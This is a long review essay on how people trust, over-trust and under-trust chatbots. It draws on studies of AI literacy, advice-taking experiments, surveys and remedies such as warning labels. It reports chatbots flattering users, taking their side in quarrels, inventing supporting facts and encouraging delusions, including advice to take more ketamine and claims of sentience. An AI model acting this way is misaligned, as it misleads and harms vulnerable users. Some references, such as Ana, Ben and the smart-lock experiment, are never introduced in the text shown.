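In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people who know less about AI tend to be more open to using it. They gave 234 students a 25-question test about AI and asked how far they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (submitting its text unedited). A student who got ten more questions right scored about half a point lower on that scale. Most people expect those who understand AI to be keener on it. When researchers asked 36 senior executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, all 36 chose the more knowledgeable ones.

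In other studies, people who knew less about AI were more interested in it for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as a sense of humour. They were also more likely to see AI doing these tasks as magical and to feel awe at it, which statistically accounted for their greater interest. For other tasks, people who knew more about AI were more interested in it.

Tully and colleagues measured whether people wanted to use AI, not whether they believed its answers, so these results don't show that people who know less about AI overtrust it. In one of the studies, with 1,000 people, those who scored lower on the test thought AI was less capable and feared it more. They may want to use it for reasons other than trust in its abilities.

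People who think they understand AI can make a different mistake. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), 246 people used ChatGPT to answer 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test. They got about 13 right, compared with 9.5 in an earlier sample of people who worked without AI, but they thought they had got 16.5. They also thought ChatGPT alone would get nearly 18, when it averaged 13.7, so much of their overconfidence in their own results may have been overconfidence in the chatbot. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, most users rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question, and many copied the question in and accepted the answer.

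People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores by more. The correlation was 0.21, so self-rated understanding accounted for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Someone who thinks highly of their technical knowledge may also think highly of their test results. The evidence is therefore weaker than Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggested in the summary "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". A more useful finding is that people with higher ratings were no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

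The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because Tully and colleagues tested what people knew, while participants in the logic study reported how much they thought they knew. A person can score low on the first measure and high on the second. Neither study randomly assigned people to learn about AI, so neither shows what effect that would have.

A user's language also affects how they interpret an answer. In 2025 Neil Rathi, Dan Jurafsky and Kaitlyn Zhou compared how people respond to a model's expressions of doubt in several languages, and found that they were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. This may be because Japanese speakers often hedge out of politeness, which makes a hedge a weaker sign of doubt. A phrase that makes English-speaking users check an answer may therefore not have the same effect when translated.

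### Politics and astrology

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall studied how people with different politics judge the same answers. They asked 24 language models 30 political questions and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the replies. The raters didn't know which model had written each answer, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), so they weren't reacting to a company's reputation. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the questions both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as leaning left, though Republicans saw a stronger slant.

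The wording of the answers must account for part of the slant that both groups saw. One reply about the death penalty, for example, argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. If people measured slant only from their own position, Democrats should have seen many of the answers as leaning right, but they mostly didn't. Both parties read the same answers, so the difference between their judgments comes from the readers. That difference doesn't show which party judged the slant more accurately, and an answer that readers find neutral can still be false.

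Users' beliefs about a chatbot's politics can also change how much it persuades them. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that Republicans who received no warning were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. Warning people of such a bias made both groups more suspicious, and the difference between them was no longer significant. The warning also made ChatGPT less persuasive. This protects people when the chatbot is wrong, but it also makes them less likely to accept a sound correction, because they can dismiss it over the chatbot's supposed party without considering the argument.

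Spiritual beliefs may affect how readily users believe what a chatbot tells them about themselves. *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) reports on 238 people who received made-up predictions about their own behaviour, supposedly based on AI, astrology or a personality test. People who found the astrological predictions more believable also tended to find the AI ones more believable, and so did people with stronger paranormal beliefs. Older and more conscientious people believed the AI predictions less.

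This is a correlation with several possible explanations. Some people may think of AI as an oracle. Others may find almost any personal description convincing, as many horoscope readers do, or may tend to give high ratings on questionnaires. In each case, a prediction can seem accurate before anything has happened to test it.

### Questions that select their own answers

Users can get confirmation of a belief even from an accurate chatbot. Someone who suspects that coffee is bad for them might ask about "the risks of caffeine" and get a correct list, while someone who likes coffee might ask about its benefits and get an equally correct one. Both lists would exist whether coffee was good or bad for people overall, so getting one is hardly any evidence either way. But each user may think that the chatbot has weighed the question and agreed with them.

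In 2025, Eugina Leung and Oleg Urminsky published a series of experiments with search engines and AI chatbots. People often chose search terms that leaned towards what they already believed, and the narrow results left those beliefs largely unchanged. When the researchers broadened the results, people changed their minds more. Most users probably typed the words that came to mind without meaning to avoid opposing views, and the software responded to those words.

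A sycophantic chatbot agrees with the user at the expense of accuracy. Training on people's ratings encourages this, because people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it had become too flattering.

### Five agreements

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that a colleague is trying to get her fired. She describes an incident to a chatbot, and it agrees that the colleague's behaviour looks deliberate. She thinks the chatbot would agree 80% of the time if she were right and 40% of the time if she were wrong, so she treats the agreement as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. Over the next week she describes four more incidents and gets four more agreements. By Bayes' rule, her odds go from 1 to 9 to

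(1/9) × 2⁵ = 32/9,

which is a probability of about 78%.

If the chatbot agrees with whatever she tells it, each agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, and her probability should still be 10%. She did the arithmetic correctly but was wrong about how the chatbot produces its replies.

A chatbot that is only sometimes sycophantic is harder to judge. Suppose it agrees automatically half the time and otherwise behaves as she thinks. It then agrees 90% of the time if she is right and 70% of the time if she is wrong. Each agreement has a likelihood ratio of 9/7, so five of them should raise her belief from 10% to 28%. Even that is too high if she describes all the incidents in one conversation, where its later agreements may follow from the first, as they could for the lawyer who asked whether her half-remembered case was real. If the last four replies follow automatically from the first, she should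 be only 12.5% sure. A disagreement would be stronger evidence, because this chatbot never disagrees automatically. One disagreement at the start should have lowered her belief to about 4%.

The process reinforces itself because her growing confidence changes what she types. On Monday she asks whether the colleague might have meant well, and by Friday how to prove that he didn't. A chatbot that adapts its answers to her opinion will then adapt them to this firmer view.

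### A model of ideal reasoners

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models this loop mathematically. A simulated user starts out 50% sure of a false claim. In each round she states an opinion, and the surer she is of the claim, the more likely she is to assert it. The chatbot then draws two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing to the false claim. It reports one of them, and she updates her belief by Bayes' rule. An impartial chatbot picks the fact at random. A sycophantic one gives whichever report best supports the opinion she just stated, and makes one up if necessary.

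The researchers varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. They counted how many users ever became 99% sure of the false claim. Very few did with an impartial chatbot. Significantly more did when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and half did when all of them were. When every reply is sycophantic, the replies contain no information about the truth, and the user ends up believing whichever side she happened to voice first.

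Forcing the chatbot to report only true facts reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The model's own numbers show why. When the user asserts the false claim, an always-sycophantic but truthful chatbot can support it unless both facts point to the truth, so it supports the claim 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. When she asserts the truth, it supports the false claim only if both facts do, which happens 0.4² = 16% of the time. If *q* is her current belief in the false claim, the share of replies that favour it is therefore

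0.64*q* + 0.16(1 − *q*) = 0.16 + 0.48*q*.

When the user is undecided, 40% of the facts she hears support the false claim, the same as with an impartial chatbot. But once she is more than about 71% sure of the claim, most of the facts she hears support it, even though all of them are true. A few early replies that happen to support the claim can take her past that point.

The researchers also simulated a user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and used its replies to estimate how often it was. She was misled much less often. She was most at risk when the chatbot was moderately sycophantic, because constant agreement made the sycophancy easier to detect. Carefully chosen true facts misled her more than invented ones, probably because the selection was harder to notice.

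The title's word "ideal" fits the first user only in that she calculates perfectly. She wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial, and this assumption causes most of the harm. The second user also reasons correctly, and she understands the chatbot, so probability theory limits how often she can be misled. If she starts at 50%, she will wrongly become 99% sure in at most 1 case in 99. This limit applies to the average over all the degrees of sycophancy she considers possible, so she can do somewhat worse with some chatbots. Chandra and colleagues are right that warnings don't remove the risk entirely, but the remaining risk in their model is small. Unlike their simulated users, real users can talk to friends or read newspapers, which might correct them, but they also make mistakes that the simulated users don't.

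### Advice about quarrels

Experiments show that sycophancy changes what people think of their own conduct. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by testing how readily 11 language models approved of what users had done. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only cases where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old, so current chatbots may agree more or less often.

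In the most realistic of the three experiments that followed, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Those it supported rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again. In an exploratory analysis of participants' messages to the other person in a dispute, 75% of those the chatbot had disagreed with apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those it had agreed with.

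Because the researchers randomly assigned people to the two chatbots, the difference between the chatbots caused these effects. But one chatbot approved and the other disapproved, with no neutral one for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. It also isn't known whether the 800 participants were wrong about their own quarrels. The other two experiments handle this second problem better because they used invented disputes based on posts whose writers the forum had blamed, and they found larger effects.

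Participants in the experiments often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair", and those who saw their adviser as more objective were more strongly affected by its approval. In one experiment, people who were told that an AI had written the reply thought less of it than people who were told that a human had, but it influenced them just as much. Cheng and colleagues also found that people often took neutral replies as approval. A friend who disapproved would probably say so, but a chatbot may go straight to practical suggestions without having judged the matter.

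Users who notice a chatbot's flattery don't always become more sceptical. Chandra and colleagues cite several studies in which some did, while others accepted the flattery as valid or even welcomed it.

### Delusions in long conversations

A small number of people have come to hold bizarre and dangerous beliefs during long exchanges with chatbots. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. By late 2025 a support group, the Human Line Project, had collected almost 300 accounts of such episodes, and press reports had linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths.

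Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, became convinced that he had made a major mathematical discovery with ChatGPT. According to *The New York Times*, he asked it for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him each time. Because the reassurances all came from the same conversation, together they may have been little better evidence than a single one. He finally stopped believing in the discovery after describing it to Google's Gemini, which had not been part of that conversation and replied that the discovery was very unlikely to be real.

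Doctors have also begun to publish case reports. In 2025 Joseph Pierre and colleagues described a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had no history of psychosis, and the chat logs show that the chatbot encouraged the belief and assured her that she wasn't crazy. But she had also gone without sleep and was taking prescription stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis. A case report like this can show that a chatbot encouraged a delusion, but not whether the patient would have become ill without it.

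In 2026 Jared Moore and colleagues analysed more than 390,000 messages from the chatbot conversations of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. About 15% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and about 21% of the chatbots' messages presented the chatbot as sentient. These claims were much more common in longer conversations. They may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have prompted more of them. The researchers chose these users because they reported harm, so the percentages don't apply to chatbot users in general.

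In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of a mental health emergency involving psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 560,000 people. The figure is hard to interpret because roughly 1 person in 300 has schizophrenia. If ChatGPT's users resembled the general population, more than 2.5 million of them would have had it anyway, and many people with psychosis would show no sign of it in a week's messages. OpenAI could have found the same 0.07% whether chatbots caused many episodes of psychosis or none. To test whether chatbots cause psychosis, researchers would need to follow similar people who use them to different degrees, or compare users of the same service before and after it became less likely to agree with them.

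## How often people trust chatbots too much, and how it is measured

A count of overtrust cases means little without something to compare it with. If nine in ten people end up agreeing with a chatbot, they may have believed it too readily, recognised good answers, or already held the same view. It therefore matters whether researchers measure how much people say they trust a chatbot, how often they agree with it, or how often it leaves them worse off.

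These measures can diverge. In the smart-lock experiment, people who had answered the assistant's questions accepted more faulty replies but reported no more general trust in it. In the population quiz, people who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted it more but didn't follow its advice more often.

### Switching to bad advice and rejecting good advice

In the standard experiment, a person answers a question alone, sees advice, and answers again. The researchers know the right answer, so they can tell whether each change of mind helped. In an invented example, a woman answers 100 yes/no questions about consumer law with advice from a chatbot that gets 80 of them right.

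| What she did | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Was right alone and kept her answer | 50 | 3 |
| Was right alone and switched | 0 | 7 |
| Was wrong alone and switched | 24 | 0 |
| Was wrong alone and kept her answer | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 |

On 10 questions, she had the right answer and the chatbot had the wrong one. She switched to the chatbot's answer on 7 of them, so she followed bad advice 70% of the time. On 30 questions, she was wrong and the chatbot was right. She kept her own answer on 6 of those, so she rejected good advice 20% of the time.

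She got 60 questions right alone and 77 with the chatbot, even though the first rate sounds alarming. Her final answer matched the chatbot's on 91 questions, but she had already given the same answer on 60 of those before she saw its advice. She switched to the chatbot's answer on the other 31, which helped on 24 questions and hurt on 7.

The rates also depend on which questions are counted. *Does More Advice Help?*, a 2024 paper on second opinions, treats over-reliance as the chance that people rely on an AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance as the chance that they don't when it is right. If relying means giving the same final answer as the AI, this woman's over-reliance is 17 out of 20, or 85%, and her under-reliance is 6 out of 80, or 7.5%. Her behaviour is the same, but the higher over-reliance figure includes ten mistakes she would have made anyway.

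The three-step design also has a weakness, because people who have committed to an answer may defend it, whereas chatbot users often ask before they have worked anything out. Some researchers therefore compare a group that has a chatbot with one that doesn't. This is closer to ordinary use, but it shows only the average effect, not which people changed their minds.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

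Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to a chatbot changes whether people decline to answer when they don't know the answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always write "I don't know" or leave the box blank. The researchers chose details that online texts seldom mention, so the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

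In the first experiment, half of the 314 participants could send each question to the model. Participants without the model declined to answer 36% of the time, and those with it declined 6% of the time. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 people, using stored wrong answers. Participants then declined 44% of the time without the model and 3% with it.

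The other three experiments also offered some participants money. These participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

| Share of all questions | No AI, no money | AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI on request (812 people)** | | | | |
| Declined | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Right | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
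| **AI on request, payment rule repeated (843 people)** | | | | |
| Declined | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Right | 28% | 11% | 27% | 16% |
| **AI answer always shown (853 people)** | | | | |
| Declined | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |
| Right | 27% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the experiment with 843 people, wrong answers replaced right answers as well as "I don't know" responses when people had AI advice. Per 100 questions, people with neither AI nor money gave 28 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and declined to answer 32. Those with AI gave 11 right answers and 87 wrong ones, and declined to answer 2. Of the 47 extra wrong answers, 30 correspond to the fall in "I don't know" responses and 17 to the fall in right answers, so some people must have given up an answer that they knew or could have worked out.

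Only the experiment with 812 people measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. When no money was involved, the average was 30 for people without AI and 76 for people with it. If these ratings are read as percentages, people without AI were well calibrated on average, since they were right 28% of the time, while people with AI were overconfident, since they were right 10% of the time. The researchers later dropped the question because it may have encouraged guessing, which would explain why fewer people declined to answer in this experiment.

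Having money at stake helped a little. Where the AI was optional, people with money at stake consulted it less often, on 4.9 questions out of six instead of 5.4 in one experiment and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in the other. They also got more answers right when AI was available. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on declining, but found no sign of this. Money increased declining by at most nine percentage points in any comparison, with or without AI.

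The amounts of money were too small to show what people would do in a serious decision. At the rates in the table, a participant with AI in the 843-person experiment would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for one without it.

If a correct answer gains as much as a wrong answer loses, answering makes sense for anyone more than 50% sure. Paid participants with AI were 74% sure on average, so most of them were right to answer given their own estimates, but those estimates were wrong.

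### What always-wrong advice can show

In an experiment where a chatbot's advice about films was always wrong and nothing warned the users, neither the answers nor people's own ignorance of the films made them hold back much. Marcoccia and colleagues also argue that this reliance can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But the participants didn't know that, and nobody told them whether their answers were right. Someone whose own chatbot usually gets film questions right had reason to expect the same here.

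The design also can't show how often people reject good advice, since it offered almost none. It can't show how often ordinary users are misled either, because that depends on how often their chatbots are wrong. When the researchers put the same six questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the hardest one, about the vehicle a character drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but they often answered the others correctly. People who followed advice of that quality would probably have scored better than people without it.

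### Cognitive surrender

Experiments that mix right and wrong advice can measure the benefit of following a chatbot as well as the harm. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used seven questions from a test in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In a well-known question of this kind, 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, and the task is to work out how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets. The answer is 5 minutes, but many people first think of 100. Participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer to the others.

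The first experiment had 359 participants. Those without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right, while those with it got 71.0% right when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. Participants with the chatbot opened the chat for just over half of the questions, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones. They were also more confident than people without the chatbot (77% against 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong.

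Shaw and Nave define cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person deliberately delegates part of a task, as with a calculator. Their three experiments had 1,372 participants. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its answer 73.2% of the time. They overruled it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and overruled it but still answered incorrectly 7.1% of the time.

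"Surrender" is a stronger word than these data support. The researchers could see what people answered but not how much they thought about it, so someone who studied the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing also counts as having surrendered. The chatbot's wrong answers were also the ones people tend to come up with on their own. People without the chatbot got more than half of the questions wrong, so many of those who "followed" a wrong answer may already have had it in mind.

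A rough calculation separates agreement from harm. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all the questions, including those for which people never opened the chat. If it had no effect on the unopened ones, it cost people a right answer in

14.3 / 52.8 ≈ 27%

of the cases in which they consulted the chatbot. That is a serious loss, but it is about a third of what the 79.8% suggests.

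The same experiment also gives a reason to use the chatbot. Half of its advice was wrong, yet people who had it got about 51% of the questions right overall, compared with 46% for people who didn't. If *a* is the share of questions on which the chatbot is right, access to it helps when

71.0*a* + 31.5(1 − *a*) > 45.8,

which is true when *a* is above about 0.36.

In the second experiment, a 30-second limit lowered people's accuracy but hardly changed how often they followed wrong advice (72%, against 75% without a limit). In the third, some people got 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned at once whether they had been right. They overruled wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others, and followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%). So they had become better at telling right advice from wrong, rather than more suspicious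 of all advice. Because they got both money and feedback, the experiment doesn't show which one helped.

Here, people who reported more trust in AI were more likely to follow the chatbot when it was wrong. A questionnaire can therefore help identify who is at risk, even though it can't measure how often they come to harm.

### Use, trust and checking in everyday life

In February, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 people and found that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024 (Guskin and Schreier, 2026, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*). About a quarter use them every day (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Concern about accuracy was one of the main reasons people gave for not using chatbots, though lack of interest was more common.

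Health is a useful test because mistakes can cause harm. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. A quarter had used a chatbot to find out what was causing symptoms, and 15% had used one to help decide whether to see a doctor. In all, 34% had used one for at least one health purpose. Of these users, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful, and 5% found it not too or not at all helpful.

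People rate chatbots less favorably when asked about accuracy. Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, an October 2025 survey, found that 18% of those who got health information from chatbots called it highly accurate, and 23% called it not too or not at all accurate. Among frequent users, 45% called it highly accurate, compared with 13% of the rest. Frequent users may have learned from experience that the answers are good, or people who already trusted chatbots may use them more.

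People can find an answer helpful without rating it highly accurate. A patient can use a chatbot to understand a lab result and still take the result to a doctor. But people also act on sources they doubt, especially when the alternative is expensive or far away. DHInsights (2026), a digital health publication, reports that 1 in 7 patients avoided a clinical visit after using AI. Some of those visits were surely unnecessary, so the figure doesn't measure how many patients made a harmful decision.

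Surveys of how often people check chatbots' answers give very different results. In F-Secure's *Consumer AI survey April 2026* (2026), 30% of users said they regularly check a chatbot's answers and 36% said they rarely or never do, although about nine in ten thought checking was fully or mostly their own responsibility. In a survey described in the National Law Review's *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI*, about 12% said they rarely or never check and 17% said they always do. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking it. Part of the difference must come from the wording, since a person can check regularly without always checking. F-Secure sells security products, so it has some interest in a worrying result.

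Counting all respondents instead of only chatbot users can make a tenfold difference to a survey figure. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* contrasts the 44% of active users who trust AI-generated news with the 4% who regularly click through to the original sources. Both figures come from the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, but the 4% is a share of all respondents, according to iMEdD Lab, a Greek journalism organisation. Among chatbot users, the figure is 42%, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The two click-through figures are consistent, because about 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, and 42% of 10% is about 4%. iMEdD Lab also reports that 20% of all respondents trust chatbot answers, which is less than half the figure for users.

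An earlier survey about AI answers in search engines, the Reuters Institute's *Gen AI and News Report 2025* (2025), found that a third of people in six countries consistently clicked through to sources and 28% rarely or never did. Many said they verified answers about health and politics elsewhere.

People may overestimate how often they check a chatbot's answers, so records of what they did are useful. The company Anthropic analysed nearly 10,000 conversations with its chatbot Claude from January 2026. In about one in eight, Claude produced something like a document, an app or code. Users in those conversations were 3.1 percentage points less likely to question Claude's reasoning, according to Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index*, and 3.7 points less likely to verify facts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index*. These differences are small, and the records don't include checking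 done outside the conversation, such as a programmer testing the code.

Even a complete record of which answers people check wouldn't measure overtrust, because some answers aren't worth checking. One person in the survey by Ryser and colleagues wrote, "if it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but gave a figure of 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. Some people who rate their trust in a chatbot in a survey may therefore be reporting how sure they need to be before acting, rather than how accurate they think it is.

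To estimate how common harmful reliance is, researchers would need to know how often chatbots are wrong on the questions people actually ask them, how often people act on the answers, and how often people would have done better by checking or deciding alone. These surveys measure none of these. The experiments measure how often people adopt wrong answers, but only on questions the researchers chose.

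### The case against a general diagnosis of overtrust

People often reject good advice from machines too. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts tended to avoid it afterwards, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster, a tendency called algorithm aversion. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people followed advice more when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person, which is called algorithm appreciation. Much of the difference may come from whether people had seen the algorithm make mistakes. Chatbot users who don't notice errors have less reason to develop an aversion.

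People also give too little weight to advice in general. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research showing that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view, although moving halfway would make them more accurate. The Pew surveys show that much of the public has doubts about AI, and some people avoid chatbots that would have helped them.

As chatbots improve, rejecting good advice starts to cause more wrong answers than following bad advice. In the 100-question example, the woman lost 7 right answers by following bad advice and missed 6 by rejecting good advice. If the chatbot were right about 95 questions and her habits stayed the same, she would lose about 2 by following bad advice and miss about 7 by rejecting good advice.

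The most difficult objection is that it is rational to follow a system that is usually better than oneself. Shaw and Nave accept this, writing that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". The woman in the example switched to bad advice 70% of the time, but she would still have done better by always agreeing with the chatbot, which would have given her 80 right answers instead of 77.

But a chatbot can be right more often than its user and still not be reliable enough to act on. At Ana's 80% threshold, where a mistake does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, the harm and good would cancel out for someone who acted on all 100 answers in the example. The objection also depends on the user having to choose between her own guess and the chatbot's answer, but she can often check, ask someone else or wait.

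An average error rate isn't enough to tell whether someone trusts a chatbot too much, because even a current model's error rate depends heavily on the situation. GPT Luna 6's diagnoses, for example, were wrong about 16% of the time when it was given the full case, but 44% of the time when it was given only a conversation. If the highest error rate a user should accept lies between those two, acting on the diagnosis would be reasonable in the first situation and a mistake in the second. A user who knows only that the model is good at diagnosis could easily act on its diagnosis in both.

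The objection therefore refutes the claim that people generally trust chatbots too much. People may still trust them too much for particular tasks, especially when errors have serious consequences and the user doesn't know how often the chatbot gets that kind of question wrong.

### Whether people grow careless as accuracy rises

Automation researchers use "complacency" to mean a loss of vigilance as people come to trust a machine. If users check a more accurate chatbot less, each remaining error is more likely to go unnoticed. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence.

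In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant built on GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. After each conversation, the student answered the question again and then learned the right answer. In the fifth conversation, the assistant always disagreed with the student, on a question the student had been unsure about.

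When the assistant argued for a false answer in that last conversation, it convinced 96% of the students for whom it had always been right before, and 71% of those for whom it had been right half the time. The two groups had only 24 and 21 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The students were also unsure about the questions, and the model had been instructed to persuade them, which ordinary chatbots usually aren't. Even an assistant that had been wrong all four times convinced 61% of its students in the last conversation, counting both true and false answers.

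Becoming less vigilant after an assistant's perfect record is reasonable, since four right answers are a reason to expect a fifth, and it doesn't necessarily increase the total harm. If an assistant is wrong in half of its disagreements with users, and they accept 71% of its false answers, they end up with about 36 false answers per 100 disagreements. If a better assistant is wrong in only 10% and users accept 96% of its false answers, they end up with about 10. At these acceptance rates, users would accept more false answers from the better assistant only if its error rate were less than about a quarter lower.

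But if people start asking the better assistant about more serious matters, and each mistake does four times as much harm, the 10 false answers do slightly more harm in total than the 36 did. Someone who began with recipes and now asks about drug doses could be worse off with the more accurate assistant.

The students' growing trust also depended on feedback, which chatbot users often don't get. Jones and colleagues report that, with feedback, helpful assistants persuaded people 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%. Without it, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people trusted helpful assistants no more than unhelpful ones. The 38% also means that people often resist a good adviser when they can't see its record.

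Across their four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that reliance tended to be high from the start and to fall only when people saw evidence of mistakes. Many users may therefore trust a chatbot from the first week, without an initial period of caution, because they have seen no reason not to. A wrong answer about cold symptoms won't change that if the cold clears up anyway.

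## What makes users read chatbot output more accurately

If users start with high trust in a chatbot and lose it only when they see mistakes, they will keep trusting it too much where mistakes stay hidden. Designers, teachers and lawmakers have therefore tried to correct users' assumptions with notices, highlighted words, links and lessons. Many of these remedies make people more cautious, but that helps only if people become cautious mainly about wrong answers.

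*The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people who trusted the chatbot more gave more accurate answers when it was right and less accurate ones when it was wrong. Simply lowering trust therefore reduces the harm but also gives up some of the benefit.

Suppose a remedy lowers the share of wrong advice that people follow by *w* percentage points, and the share of right advice by *r* points. Let *a* be how often the chatbot is right when it disagrees with the user. If following wrong advice costs as much as following right advice gains, the remedy helps only when (1 − *a*)*w* is greater than *ar*, which means

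*a* < *w* / (*w* + *r*).

If *w* and *r* are equal, the remedy helps only if the chatbot is wrong in more than half of its disagreements with users. For Ana, a mistake is four times as bad, so equal reductions help as long as *a* is below 0.8. A remedy that lowers only *w* helps with any chatbot that makes mistakes.

### Reminders that no person is there

Ben pictured an employee behind the shop's reply, and Thongbue Wongbandue believed that "Big sis Billie" was waiting for him in New York. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested the obvious remedy, a notice that nobody is there, with 2,610 people. Participants told a chatbot about a real quarrel of their own. The chatbot was built on GPT-4o and had hidden instructions to treat their conduct as justified. One group saw no notice, and another saw a banner above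 the whole conversation that read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The banner had no detectable effect on how far people trusted the chatbot, how sure they were of being in the right, or how willing they were to make amends.

Most of them presumably already knew they were talking to a machine, so they had no false belief for a notice to correct. A notice could have mattered more to Wongbandue if he believed he was talking to a person.

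Repeatedly reminding users that they are talking to a chatbot may also do harm. In a February 2026 opinion paper, described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and her colleague Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminders will do little for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation, and may increase the distress of those who are already isolated. Someone who talks to a chatbot because she has no one else would learn nothing from the notice and would be reminded of her loneliness every few hours. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, Campos-Castillo also points to a young person who died by suicide and whose final message said they wanted to join the chatbot in its reality.

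This argument rests on psychology and individual cases, not a trial. Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle it either, because they didn't measure loneliness or distress. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo don't reject reminders altogether. They think reminders are less risky in less emotional conversations, and they want research on when and how to deliver them.

A developer could instead make the chatbot write less like a person. In 2024 Michelle Cohn and colleagues gave 2,165 Americans answers from a simulated language model that referred to itself either as "I" or as "the system". People rated the "I" answers as more accurate and less risky in only one of the contexts tested. Adding a voice to the text raised accuracy ratings overall. These ratings don't show whether less humanlike wording would help people reject wrong answers in particular. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, a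 less conversational assistant made false health claims less credible, but every answer contained misinformation, so the same style might have made true claims less credible too.

### Warnings about flattery

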